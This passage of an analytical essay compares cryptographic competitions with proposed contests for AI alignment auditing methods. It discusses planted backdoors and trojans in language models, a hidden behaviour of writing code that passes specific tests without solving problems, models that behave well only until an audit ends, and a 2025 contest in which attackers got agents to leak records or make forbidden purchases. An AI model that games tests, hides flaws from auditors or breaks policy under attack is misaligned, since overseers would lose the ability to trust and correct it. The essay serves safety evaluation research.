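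Another complication is that the scores measure the agent as well as the tool. The agent never used the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, a tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, because the hidden behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The tools might rank differently if a more capable agent, or a person, used them. This suggests that competition entrants should submit a complete automated auditor, as in Hubinger's plan, rather than a tool for somebody else's agent.

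AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and an agent that makes ten guesses isn't penalised if nine are wrong. An organiser could fix this by adding clean models and allowing fewer guesses. Each tool's score is based on 896 audits, but these cover only 14 behaviours, and adding more behaviours would be harder than fixing the false-alarm problem.

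### Telling a flawed model from its twin

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that made the blue team's job easier by supplying two models, one with a planted flaw and one without. The blue team had to pick out the flawed model and, if possible, identify the flaw. The contest had six rounds, two with small image classifiers and four with language models, and the red team offered hints.

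In the first round, the flawed classifier labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The blue team tried five methods. The best was to make the kind of small, error-increasing changes to images that Carlini describes and see how each model responded. This identified the flawed model 82 per cent of the time, and every time once a hint had directed the team to trucks, although it never revealed the triangle. Another method, which compares the parts of an image that each model relies on, was right for 11 pairs out of 15. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. A method that compares the models' internal features was right for 9 out of 15, which random guessing would match or beat 30 per cent of the time. The study therefore shows that the first method was good at this task, but gives little evidence about the order of the others.

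The blue team found few equivalents of these methods for language models. Without any hints, it got one model to disclose secret instructions. In most other rounds, it learned what was wrong only by asking about the right subject. For example, the red team had tried to remove one model's knowledge of Harry Potter. After a strong hint, the blue team discovered this by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to various book titles. Balappanawar and colleagues consider it a result in its own right that methods failed to carry over between types of model, and this matches what happened when TrojAI moved between domains.

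### Signs of planting

In the fourth round of that study, the red team trained a language model to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. The blue team could see at once which model had been modified, because the training had added layers that the other model lacked, but this didn't help them find out what was wrong with it. Balappanawar and colleagues describe the difference as unintended. The illustrative call requires clean models to receive equal extra training, which would have prevented it.

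TrojAI had a version of this problem on a larger scale. If a red team makes many models by retraining one original, a detector can compare each suspect with the original and look for odd changes. NIST found that this made detection significantly easier, so it trained models from scratch when it had the resources to, but it could not do this for large language models. Weight analysis did better on retrained models and trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch, so the way an organiser makes the models partly determines which method wins.

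Smaller choices in how a trojan is trained also affect how easy it is to detect. NIST's partners trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 40 trojaned language models to test whether they could detect when a trojan was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when the red team had trained the model to produce the target text straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later in the answer. No other training choice the partners examined made nearly as much difference.

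AuditBench acknowledges that its planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, but it has no set of natural cases to show how much easier. Anthropic's game had no natural cases either, because the researchers chose the objective and trained the model to have it.

TrojAI came closest to studying flaws that nobody had planted. Its staff found that some clean models had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit these much like a trojan. Detectors often flagged such models, and the scoring counted these flags as false alarms. Reese and colleagues think that some of the methods could help people find and fix ordinary safety flaws, so a few of the false alarms may have been the detectors' most useful findings. A future organiser could fund investigations of the clean models that several good entries flag.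 But such shortcuts are very different from hidden objectives, and these trials provide no evidence that a method which finds planted objectives would also find one that arose by itself.

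## What surviving a public attack phase proves

Suppose nobody breaks an auditing method during two years of public attack. A developer thinking of relying on it would want to know how likely it is to fail later. Nobody can answer this, because no auditing method has gone through such a process. Cryptographers do have decades of records on the designs they attacked, and some of those designs failed long after the attack phase ended.

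### How often a survivor turns out to be breakable

Bernstein offers a simple model. Let *p*(*M*) be the probability that someone publishes a break of a proposal within *M* months of its appearance, and let *p*(∞) be the probability that someone ever does. After 36 months, a proposal is in one of three states:

- Someone has published a break. This has probability *p*(36).
- It is breakable, but nobody has published a break yet. This has probability *p*(∞) − *p*(36).
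- It is secure. This has probability 1 − *p*(∞).

An organiser who drops the broken proposals and picks one of the others at random is choosing between the last two states, which together have probability 1 − *p*(36). The chance that the winner is breakable is therefore

(*p*(∞) − *p*(36)) / (1 − *p*(36))

Bernstein illustrates the risk with made-up figures. Out of 1,000 proposals, attackers break 100 in the first 36 months after they appear and another 10 by month 180. At least 10 of the 900 proposals that survived to month 36 were therefore breakable, and more could fall after month 180. A winner chosen at random from those 900 has at least a 1.1 per cent chance of being breakable, which Bernstein thinks should bother people. Cryptographers worry about a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance that a user picks a weak key, while the chance that this competition picks a weak algorithm for everyone is above one in a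 hundred.

To reach this result, he assumes that proposals break independently of one another, which is false when several rest on the same mathematics. He also assumes that the public eventually finds every attack a secret attacker would find, an assumption he calls optimistic. Finally, he assumes that competition entries are no weaker than other proposals and that the organiser chooses among the survivors at random.

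Real organisers don't choose at random, and NIST picked Rijndael largely for its performance. Bernstein repeats the calculation for an organiser who picks the fastest unbroken entry. If there are plenty of fast entries, the formula is nearly the same, except that *p* now describes only fast designs. If fast designs tend to fail late, choosing for speed would be riskier than choosing at random, though he acknowledges that the data might show the opposite.

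One of his examples of a late failure is MD5, a hash function from 1992. Cryptanalysts raised alarms about it, but nobody publicly broke it until 12 years after its publication. By 2010 at the latest, whoever wrote the Flame malware was exploiting MD5 with a variant of the attack that no researcher had published.

### What happened to the post-quantum submissions

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) used data from the 69 complete submissions to NIST's post-quantum process. He counted a submission as broken if published attacks on its smallest version take less work than trying every 128-bit AES key. When this was unclear from the literature, he counted the submission as unbroken, so the true failure rates could be much higher.

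| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

(NIST's own list for the second round had 26 names. Several were mergers, and the table counts the original submissions.)

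The second row applies the formula to data. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions during the first round, which ended about 13 months after the deadline, and had broken 33 by November 2023. A random survivor of the first round therefore had a chance of (33 − 21)/(69 − 21), or 25 per cent, of being broken over the next five years. Six of the twelve submissions broken later can be attacked in practice. For example, a laptop can recover a secret key of the signature scheme Rainbow in about 53 hours on average. Attacks on the other six would take an estimated 2⁷⁰ to 2⁹⁷ steps.

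A longer attack phase seems to help. Going by the publication dates of the attacks that Bernstein cites, 38 submissions were still unbroken at the end of 2020, three years after the deadline. By November 2023 researchers had broken two of these, Rainbow and SIKE, or about 5 per cent. Two failures are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate could easily be under 1 per cent or as high as 18. The 38 had also had less time to fail. Still, a one-year attack phase in an alignment competition would probably leave many weak entries unbroken.

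More surprisingly, the submissions NIST chose did worse than those it passed over. A random choice of 28 from the 48 would on average have included seven of the twelve late failures, and NIST's included ten. Bernstein puts the chance of this below one in a hundred, but his figure is the chance of both at least ten failures among the 28 and no more than twelve among the 48. Given twelve failures, a random choice would include ten or more of them about 4 per cent of the time. The failures were also far from independent. One paper broke four submissions that used the same kind of error-correcting code, and two other papers broke two each, so seven lines of attack account for all twelve failures.

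This is weak evidence that NIST chose badly. It also gives little reason to trust experts to pick out the sound designs among the unbroken ones. Bernstein suggests, among other explanations, that NIST favoured speed over security, and that its choices attracted more attackers than the submissions it dropped. If the second explanation is right, some of the dropped submissions may have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

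### SIKE

SIKE is the best-known case of a late failure. It was based on a 2011 key-exchange method, and by 2022 its supporters could advertise it as "a decade unscathed". Cloudflare and Google had used it in a large-scale experiment. In 2022 NIST chose it as one of four candidates for further study in a fourth round, and called it attractive because its keys and encrypted messages were small.

A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks. One attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version meant to be as strong as AES with a 128-bit key. Follow-up work broke the largest version, designed to withstand 2²⁵⁶ steps, in 11 seconds.

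Block ciphers usually fail more gradually than SIKE did. Attackers break a version with a few rounds, then one with a few more, so everyone can see the security margin shrink. SIKE's margin went from enormous to nothing in one summer, although some experts had already publicly doubted its security. Bernstein argues that experts typically notice a dangerous structure in a design, usually a resemblance to something already broken, before anyone turns it into an attack. An organiser could therefore consider experts' doubts as well as successful attacks.

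He tried this in CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, by filling the selection committee with leading cryptographers. Nobody publicly broke any of the winners in the 59 months he had evidence for. But he says he doesn't know how to prove that expert judgement is more reliable than choosing the fastest unbroken entry. He also says that marking down every design someone calls dangerous would lead rival entrants to make superficial accusations.

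NIST fared reasonably well with SIKE, because the algorithm was broken before NIST had standardised anything based on it. The organisers of eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, were less lucky. They named F-FCSR as one of their eight winners, but had to remove it five months later because researchers had found a very efficient attack that needs only 13 megabytes of the cipher's output.

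A design can also survive because everyone misjudged a type of attack. During the AES competition, Rijndael's designers and NIST wrongly said the cipher was not vulnerable to timing attacks, in which an attacker works out the key from how long encryption takes. These attacks work on common implementations however many rounds the cipher has, so the security margin that people argued about in New York did not protect against them. An auditing method could similarly withstand every procedure the rules allow and fail on a model whose flaw the rules excluded, such as a trigger that nobody could guess.

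### Too few attackers

Some breaks take ten years. Bernstein's preferred explanation is that few experts are able and willing to attack designs in public, and there are very many designs to attack. A more complicated possibility is that each of these breaks requires a long chain of ideas that people can only have one after another.

Suppose these experts can spare 30 person-years a year. A competition with 10 entries could give each one three person-years of attention annually, while a competition with 60 could give each one half a person-year. Every new entry takes time away from the others, and a competition produces many entries that nobody would otherwise have designed. It may also draw in some cryptanalysts who would otherwise have worked on something else. But Bernstein isn't convinced that an entry in a competition gets more analysis per year than a proposal outside one. He is also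 unsure whether having everyone work on the same topic leads to breakthroughs or just to duplicated effort.

BIG QUAKE and Round2 seem to have survived the first round because they received too little attention. The attacks that later broke them were simple and extremely fast.

Organisers can concentrate attackers on fewer entries, as NIST did when it cut the AES field from 15 to five. Even then, it allowed only nine months for final comments. NESSIE, a European project evaluating cryptographic algorithms at about the same time, considered the effort spent on the five finalists "very limited". For comparison, it cited the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES in the 1970s.

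An alignment competition would probably have a worse shortage of attackers, at least at first, unless AI systems can do part of the work. To attack an auditing method under the illustrative call, someone has to invent a way of training models with hidden behaviour and pay for up to 1,000 chip-hours. The entrants may be the best-qualified people for this, so the organiser could require every team to spend some time attacking its rivals' entries. The organiser should also record how many hours attackers put into each entry, since an entry can remain unbroken after two years either because it is sound or because few people were interested in attacking it.

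### A contest for defences that never fail

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest along these lines for image classifiers. Defenders would submit programs that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers would get the complete code and could submit any picture that a panel of human judges unanimously agreed showed a bird or a bicycle. One confident wrong answer would break the defence. To prevent a program from winning by declining everything, the rules required it to get at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures right.

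Brown and colleagues chose the task because it is so easy for a person that nobody would have to argue about whether an attack had succeeded. They also wanted the contest to have no fixed end date. They would publish new attacks every week, and a new defence would have to withstand all the earlier attacks before it could enter. A review board would pick the most promising defences and put a small prize on breaking each one. The first of these defences to go unbroken for 90 days would win half of the total prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

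The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks to make sure that the task was feasible. They expected it to attract defences that could beat only those three attacks. An undefended classifier was right on 1.6 per cent of the pictures from one attack and 4 per cent from another. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100 per cent on all three. The organisers' page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, reports that they were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates that note to April 2020 and shows no changes to the project's files between September 2020 and July 2024. The two-sided phase seems never to have started.

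So nobody found out whether a defence could last 90 days, but the prospects were poor. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, Carlini describes how he and three colleagues picked thirteen recent defences that looked interesting and broke every one. The designers of ten had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, as researchers advise, but hadn't found the attacks that worked.

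A high failure rate like this makes survival less reassuring, as the formula shows. Suppose attackers break 95 per cent of proposals within 36 months and 96 per cent eventually. One proposal in a hundred fails late, as in the example with 1,000 proposals, but now only five in a hundred survive the 36 months. Each survivor therefore has a 20 per cent chance of being breakable, instead of about 1 per cent. If attackers eventually break 99 per cent of proposals, the chance is 80 per cent. Before trusting the one alignment technique that outlasted all the others, people should ask how many others there were and how quickly they were broken.

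### Twenty-two models and no survivors

Attackers did get a turn in a much larger contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases or payment systems to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper by researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports the results. The UK institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and the prizes totalled $171,800.

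The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools and a policy for the agent to follow. Participants tried to make the agents break the policy, for instance by disclosing private records or making a forbidden purchase. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, including some not yet public. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts. The UK institute and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, coordinated the judging.

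*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to violate its policy on every type of behaviour the contest targeted. This result is an observation about real systems and doesn't depend on Vassilev's theorem.

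The attackers also had less information than a cryptanalyst does, because they didn't know which model they were attacking and couldn't examine its parameters. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the paper found that extra computing time for reasoning made little consistent difference. The models are all from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be harder to break, but the result gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will produce a model that survives.

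NIST's competitions, by contrast, have always had survivors that NIST could compare on speed and simplicity, such as the ten AES entries with no major attack against them. The organisers of the 2025 contest would have had no surviving entries to compare.

The standard was stricter than the one for ciphers, however. One success among thousands of attempts was enough to count a model as broken, whereas a cipher remains unbroken if an attack has only a tiny chance of working and its expected computation is still above the designers' claim. The companies also hadn't made any claims for attackers to refute. Roughly one attempt in 29 succeeded across the contest, so a company that had promised "fewer than one in ten" might well have kept its promise, though that rate would probably be too high for a customer such as a bank.

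The contest also tested safeguards against misuse, not auditing methods. The closest an auditing method has come to surviving a public attack phase is a TrojAI detector that got a perfect score, but the people who planted the trojans weren't trying to defeat that particular detector.

### Ranking entries by the cost of attack

Even if attackers break every entry, an organiser could still ask which was hardest to break. Suppose one safeguard lets through one attempt in 20 and another lets through one in 100. The second takes an attacker five times as many attempts to break, on average. But after 500 independent attempts both will almost certainly have failed, so a contest that records only survival would treat them as equals.

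In another contest from 2018, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, attackers looked for the smallest change to an image that would fool a classifier, and defenders tried to build classifiers that withstood changes as well as possible. An organiser can use the size of that change to rank defences even if all of them eventually fail. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, who ran the contest, also encouraged attacks that needed few queries to the model. But real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Brown and colleagues deliberately dropped that restriction, and they wanted models that make no confident mistakes at all, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find. This made their test more realistic, but it meant they couldn't use the size of the change as a convenient measure.

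For alignment, the obvious measure is how much work an attack takes. Cryptographers already define a break that way, although they disagree about the units. Bernstein points out that NIST rated the difficulty of one standard attack on a hash function at 2¹²⁸ in its draft call for post-quantum algorithms and at 2¹⁴⁶ in the final version four months later, because NIST had changed what it was counting.

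But cryptographers measure the work needed to carry out an attack that somebody has already found. The attack on SIKE took ten minutes of computing, a figure that excludes the eleven years that passed before anyone thought of it. Most attacks on a language model take almost no effort to carry out once someone has written them down. The hard part is finding them, and the difficulty depends on who is looking, what they have read and how lucky they are, as well as on the model.

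The 2025 contest's organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With a single query, the models violated their policies on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten, most of them did so on close to 100 per cent. This test measures how easily an attacker can reuse attacks from a good collection, which can be much easier than finding new ones. The differences between models nearly disappear by ten queries, so a ranking based on 100 would be almost useless.

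The prize money comes to $2.77 per successful attack, but finding a new attack cost more than that, because participants also gave their time and could reuse any attack they had found. Some prizes encouraged reuse by rewarding the number of breaks. The success rates for individual models also have problems. Anthropic's Claude models did best, but OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had had weeks of practice, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it.

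An organiser could get better figures by controlling who attacks what. For example, 20 experienced attackers might each spend 40 hours on every entry, in a random order, while the organiser records each new break. If they found 16 independent breaks in an entry over those 800 hours, the estimate would be about 50 hours per break. The margin of error is wide, from about 31 hours to 87, but the estimate would still distinguish that entry from one that takes five hours per break.

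The same method gives a lower bound on the time needed to break an entry that survives. If nobody breaks an entry in 800 hours, the 3/*n* rule gives a rate of at most three breaks per 800 hours, with 95 per cent confidence, or an average of at least 267 hours per break. This bound applies only to similar attackers using the methods they know. It also assumes that breaks arrive at a steady rate, but one new idea can suddenly cut the time needed to almost nothing, as happened with SIKE. The organiser would therefore have to repeat the test whenever someone published an important new attack.

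The organiser could make better use of attackers' time by reusing their attacks. In the 2025 contest, attacks that succeeded on the more resistant models usually also worked on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An organiser could therefore assign the best attackers to the strongest entries, then try the attacks they find on all the others.

For auditing methods, I'd expect the most useful ranking to combine cost with how badly an entry fails.

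Suppose two entries both claim to detect 95 per cent of flawed models, and attackers with the same budget refute both claims. Against the most effective attack anyone found, the first entry still catches 80 per cent of the flawed models and the second catches 30 per cent. A developer who has to use something would sensibly choose the first, even though both claims failed.

A ranking always has a top entry, though, even when every entry is bad, as happened in TrojAI's rounds for removing trojans from language models. An organiser who ranks alignment methods by cost would need to set a minimum standard before the entries arrive, like Triple DES for AES, and be willing to announce that no entry met it.

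## Whether models change too quickly for a multi-year process

NIST took 45 months to get from its first AES announcement to the choice of Rijndael. AI models change much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. It found in 2026 that the top model on this index kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 28 times during a process as long as AES. An organiser who announced such a process in January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, would name the winner in October 2026.

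A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, so counting changes of leader exaggerates the problem. But some improvements are large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes it, reports that the best model scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and that the best like-for-like score had reached 62.7 per cent by September.

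The organiser therefore risks testing entries on obsolete models and recommending a method that later stops working, although a method that worked on the old models may still work on the new ones.

### Testing on obsolete models

Suppose the organiser picks four open-weight models when it announces the contest and keeps to the AES timetable. The models will be 17 months old when the entries arrive and nearly four years old when it chooses a winner.

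The models' age matters because some flaws require abilities that weaker models lack. A red team can train a fairly weak model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, but it can't train that model to behave well until an audit is over if the model isn't capable of working out that it is being audited. An auditing method could therefore catch every flaw the red teams planted in old models without having been tested on the kinds of flaw that worry people most in new ones.

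The organiser can avoid much of this by choosing the test models late, for example in the week that submissions close. Entrants need practice models and a description of how their code will access a suspect model, but they don't need to know which models the test will use. Some methods that read a model's internals would then fail because the newest models had an unfamiliar architecture, but a developer would want to know that.

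### Whether a method keeps working

Choosing the models late doesn't help with the other problem, which is that developers will use the winning method on models released after the ones it was tested on.

The trials held so far offer little direct evidence about whether techniques that work on one model will work on later ones. AuditBench planted its behaviours in copies of a single model, so it can't show whether the best tool would do as well on a larger model or on that model's successor. TrojAI offers more evidence because it covered models of many sizes, and weight analysis did worse on the larger ones.

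But changes in training methods may be a bigger difficulty than size. In both trials, methods that had done well failed when the organisers changed how they trained the flawed models. Developers often change their training methods, so an auditing method could stop working on a new model that is no larger than the old one.

Attacks may carry over to new models more easily than defences do. The organisers of the 2025 agent contest tried their collection of successful attacks on models that had not been in the contest, and the attacks worked on those too. An attacker can try the whole collection and needs only one attack to work, whereas a developer needs an auditing method to keep catching nearly everything.

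An organiser could measure how well techniques transfer to newer models by freezing the entries at the deadline and testing them on each major model released over the next few years, with the same behaviours planted in the same way. It would allow no changes to the code except an automatic retraining step of the kind TrojAI required. Any new behaviours that red teams planted would need a separate test, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score was due to the model or to the behaviours.

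This takes a while to produce strong evidence. By the sample-size formula, a method that passed on six new generations of models in a row could still have a 39 per cent chance of failing on the next. Even if it passed on all 28 of the leading models in an AES-length process, the chance could be 10 per cent. The calculation optimistically assumes that the generations are independent and that the next change will be like the previous ones. Still, the rapid turnover of models gives the organiser more tests of transfer each year.

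### What open-weight models leave open

An open-weight model gives the contest a fixed target, whereas a company can alter or retire a closed model partway through. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so a developer of closed models would have to assume that the winning method transfers to a more capable system as well as to a later one. A company that publishes a model's parameters also doesn't have to publish its training data, so in the ranking for methods that search this data, entrants might see only the small amount that the red team added. Searching that would be much easier than the search a developer would face.

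A company could plant flaws in copies of its latest model and privately run the finalists on them. This would be closer to real use than any test the organiser could run on open-weight models. However, outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of the results, and the government's experience with SKIPJACK suggests that many wouldn't trust it.

### Fixed methods, fresh models and expiring approval

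One reply is that the competition should vet methods rather than models. A method's code and the written claim attached to it can stay the same for years while models change, so attackers would have something stable to study, as they did with Rijndael. This works better for auditing methods than for training recipes, whose settings often have to change with the model.

The organiser could also add new target models each round. It should keep testing entries on the old ones, despite the extra computing, because otherwise it couldn't compare an entry that arrived in the second round with one that dropped out in the first.

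Shorter rounds could miss flaws and would still not keep pace with model changes. In the post-quantum process, a quarter of the submissions that survived the first year of attack have since been broken. Cutting the AES attack phase from 28 months to three would still leave the 17 months before the submission deadline, for a total of 20 months. By Epoch AI's figure, the lead would change about 12 times in that period.

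Making approval expire would probably help more. NIST can recommend a cipher for decades, but the organiser of an alignment competition might approve a method for one year, or until models pass a stated score on a capability test. The second rule suits the problem better because scores can stay level for a year or jump within a few months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Developers would need another method to switch to when an approval expires, so the organiser would also have to keep testing the runners-up.

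These replies all assume that attackers will need about as long as they did in the past. An event in one of NIST's own processes in the summer of 2026 makes this doubtful.

### How HAWK works and who had attacked it

HAWK is a digital signature scheme. A signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It starts with a very simple grid and disguises it with a transformation. The public key describes the disguised grid, and the secret key is the transformation that reveals the simple one.

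HAWK's designers published the idea in 2022, and in July 2023 NIST accepted it as one of 40 entries in its new call for signature schemes. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (14 May 2026) listed HAWK among the nine that advanced to the third round, which the agency expected to last about two years. NIST liked HAWK's speed but wrote that understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions" more completely would be a primary challenge.

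Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown, in *HAWK*, that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the disguised grid could recover a key with roughly the square root of the work, which halves the number of bits of security. They knew of no such symmetry that an attacker could find, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

Then, in June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues published an apparently much stronger result. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (2026) described an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows so slowly with key size that larger keys give little protection. The algorithm relied on four unproved assumptions about numbers, which the researchers had not tested, so they said they were not claiming a break.

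In the talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University, explains how he tested them. He implemented the algorithm in two days with two commercial AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The algorithm makes random guesses until one works, so its running time depends on how many guesses it needs. In his tests, 17 of 2,467 guesses worked in dimension 8. None of 51 worked in dimension 16, but so few attempts prove little. He had better evidence from a quantity related to the number of guesses, which grew about 360-fold when the dimension doubled, while the paper's estimate for the number of guesses implied growth of about eightfold. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published his analysis on 5 July, ten days after the paper appeared.

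### The attack that led to HAWK's withdrawal

By then HAWK's designers knew about another attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry, and that Anthropic told the designers in June. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026) points out in its newsletter that the designers had been able to check the mathematics for weeks, so the overnight withdrawal does not show how long it took to evaluate the attack.

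Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack in three steps:

1. Use the public key to compute a second grid with half as many dimensions as the disguised one. One of its shortest vectors (a vector here is the line from the origin to a grid point) encodes a symmetry of the disguised grid.
2. Find the shortest vectors of the second grid. This is the expensive step.
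3. Use van Gent and Pulles's method to turn the symmetry into a key that signs messages as well as the original does.

Earlier researchers had tried to exploit a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which swaps *i* and −*i*. The new attack uses a symmetry that changes the sign of the basic number from which HAWK builds its grid. The gain comes from step 2, which cuts the dimension of the search for short vectors nearly in half. The computation needed for this search grows exponentially with the dimension.

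| Version | Dimension of the search, before and after | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2⁶² | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The first row gives the cost of a single search, while the other rows count every elementary operation in the whole attack, so the units differ. Anthropic's post gives 2⁶⁴ instead of 2⁶² as the earlier cost for HAWK-256. The figures for the two larger versions are cautious upper limits. Using a less rigorous method, Straznickas and Weis put those costs at about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷, with exponents much closer to half the original ones.

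HAWK-256 was a practice target the designers had provided for cryptanalysts. The versions meant for use still could not be broken in practice, because nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations. But the attack on HAWK-512 takes about four trillion times less work than the designers had estimated, so it counts as a break in the sense used for ciphers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers could have repaired HAWK, for example by doubling its parameters, but said that the repairs would make it uncompetitive.

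### Sixty hours and one missing step

Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, and the work cost an estimated $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. Their supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised them on managing the project.

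The attack was easy to check because it is a working program. Straznickas and Weis recovered the signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each in a few hours on a 96-core server. HAWK's reference software accepted messages signed with the recovered keys. Straznickas and Weis did not try HAWK-512. HAWK's designers reviewed the work before publication and gave feedback on who deserved credit for its components.

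Experts disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. In a message to NIST's forum that Saarinen reproduces, Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the June paper, called the moment historic. He concluded that "humans are slower than AI", and said AI had also helped colleagues find the error in his team's own attack. Two cryptographers at Dutch institutions are more reserved in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Daan van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing from his work with Pulles. Léo Ducas, who helped design HAWK, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier because people know where they want to go. A human reached similar results later the same week.

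Both accounts fit the dates. Van Gent and Pulles published their paper in May 2025, and the missing step was there to find for the next thirteen months. The model found it in less than three days of work. So HAWK is good evidence that AI can finish an attack quickly when people have already done most of the work. It is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has started, and alignment has many more of those.

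### Results on other ciphers

HAWK might have been a lucky case, so it helps to look at a test with many schemes. *CryptanalysisBench*, which takes most of its designs from NIST's processes, gives an AI agent a scheme's source code and asks it to write a program that breaks the scheme. The benchmark then runs the program again with new random keys, so nobody has to judge the attack by reading it. Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview, broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke 32.

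Some of these successes came from remembering published attacks. Memorization is less of a worry for the other 142 schemes, which have no known practical attack. The five models tested broke between six and twelve of them at full strength. Some of these attacks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification or mistakes in its software. But two models independently found the same way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an entry in NIST's lightweight cryptography process. *CryptanalysisBench* describes this as a previously unreported flaw in the design itself.

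AES held up much better. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a version with seven of the ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't extend to the full cipher.

### Whether AI could shorten the attack phase

AI attackers would ease the shortage of experts that Bernstein blames for many late breaks. Spending $100,000 on AI attacks against each of forty entries would cost the organiser $4 million. Every entry would get the same attention, so none would survive merely because the experts found another one more interesting.

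Alignment breaks could also be fairly easy to check. Under the illustrative call, the organiser can run an attacker's procedure for making flawed models and see whether the auditing method misses them, much as HAWK's designers could run the program that recovered keys. The AES attack, by contrast, is far too slow to run in full. Mythos Preview devised it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An organiser that accepted attacks existing only on paper could easily receive more than its staff could check.

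Attacks on auditing methods would take longer to develop than attacks on ciphers, though. An AI agent can test an idea about a small cipher in seconds, but it has to train a model to test an idea about hiding a flaw. At $3 per chip-hour, the 1,000 chip-hours allowed in the illustrative call would cost $3,000, so the budget for one HAWK-sized attack would pay for about 33 full attempts and nothing else. Agents could save money by starting with small models, if the results transferred to larger ones.

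A failed AI attack is also hard to interpret. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find and made no progress. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. After that message and a few more like it, the model found the improved attack. If he had stopped after the first runs, the record would have shown only that an advanced AI had attacked seven-round AES without success. The organiser should therefore publish the prompts and the amount of computing behind every failed attack, and let other people try different prompts.

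The best AI models for attacking entries may not be available to every team. Saarinen compares the politics of closed American models to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and says that open science needs powerful open models. A company with the best unreleased model could use it to attack its rivals' entries, while the rivals would have no equally good model to use against the company's entry. The organiser could instead run the AI attacks for every team, using whichever models companies were willing to supply.

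### What past survival is worth

If attackers suddenly improve, the years a design has already survived become weaker evidence of its security. Bernstein's formula cannot account for a new kind of attacker. HAWK had survived three years in NIST's process before a model like Mythos Preview examined it.

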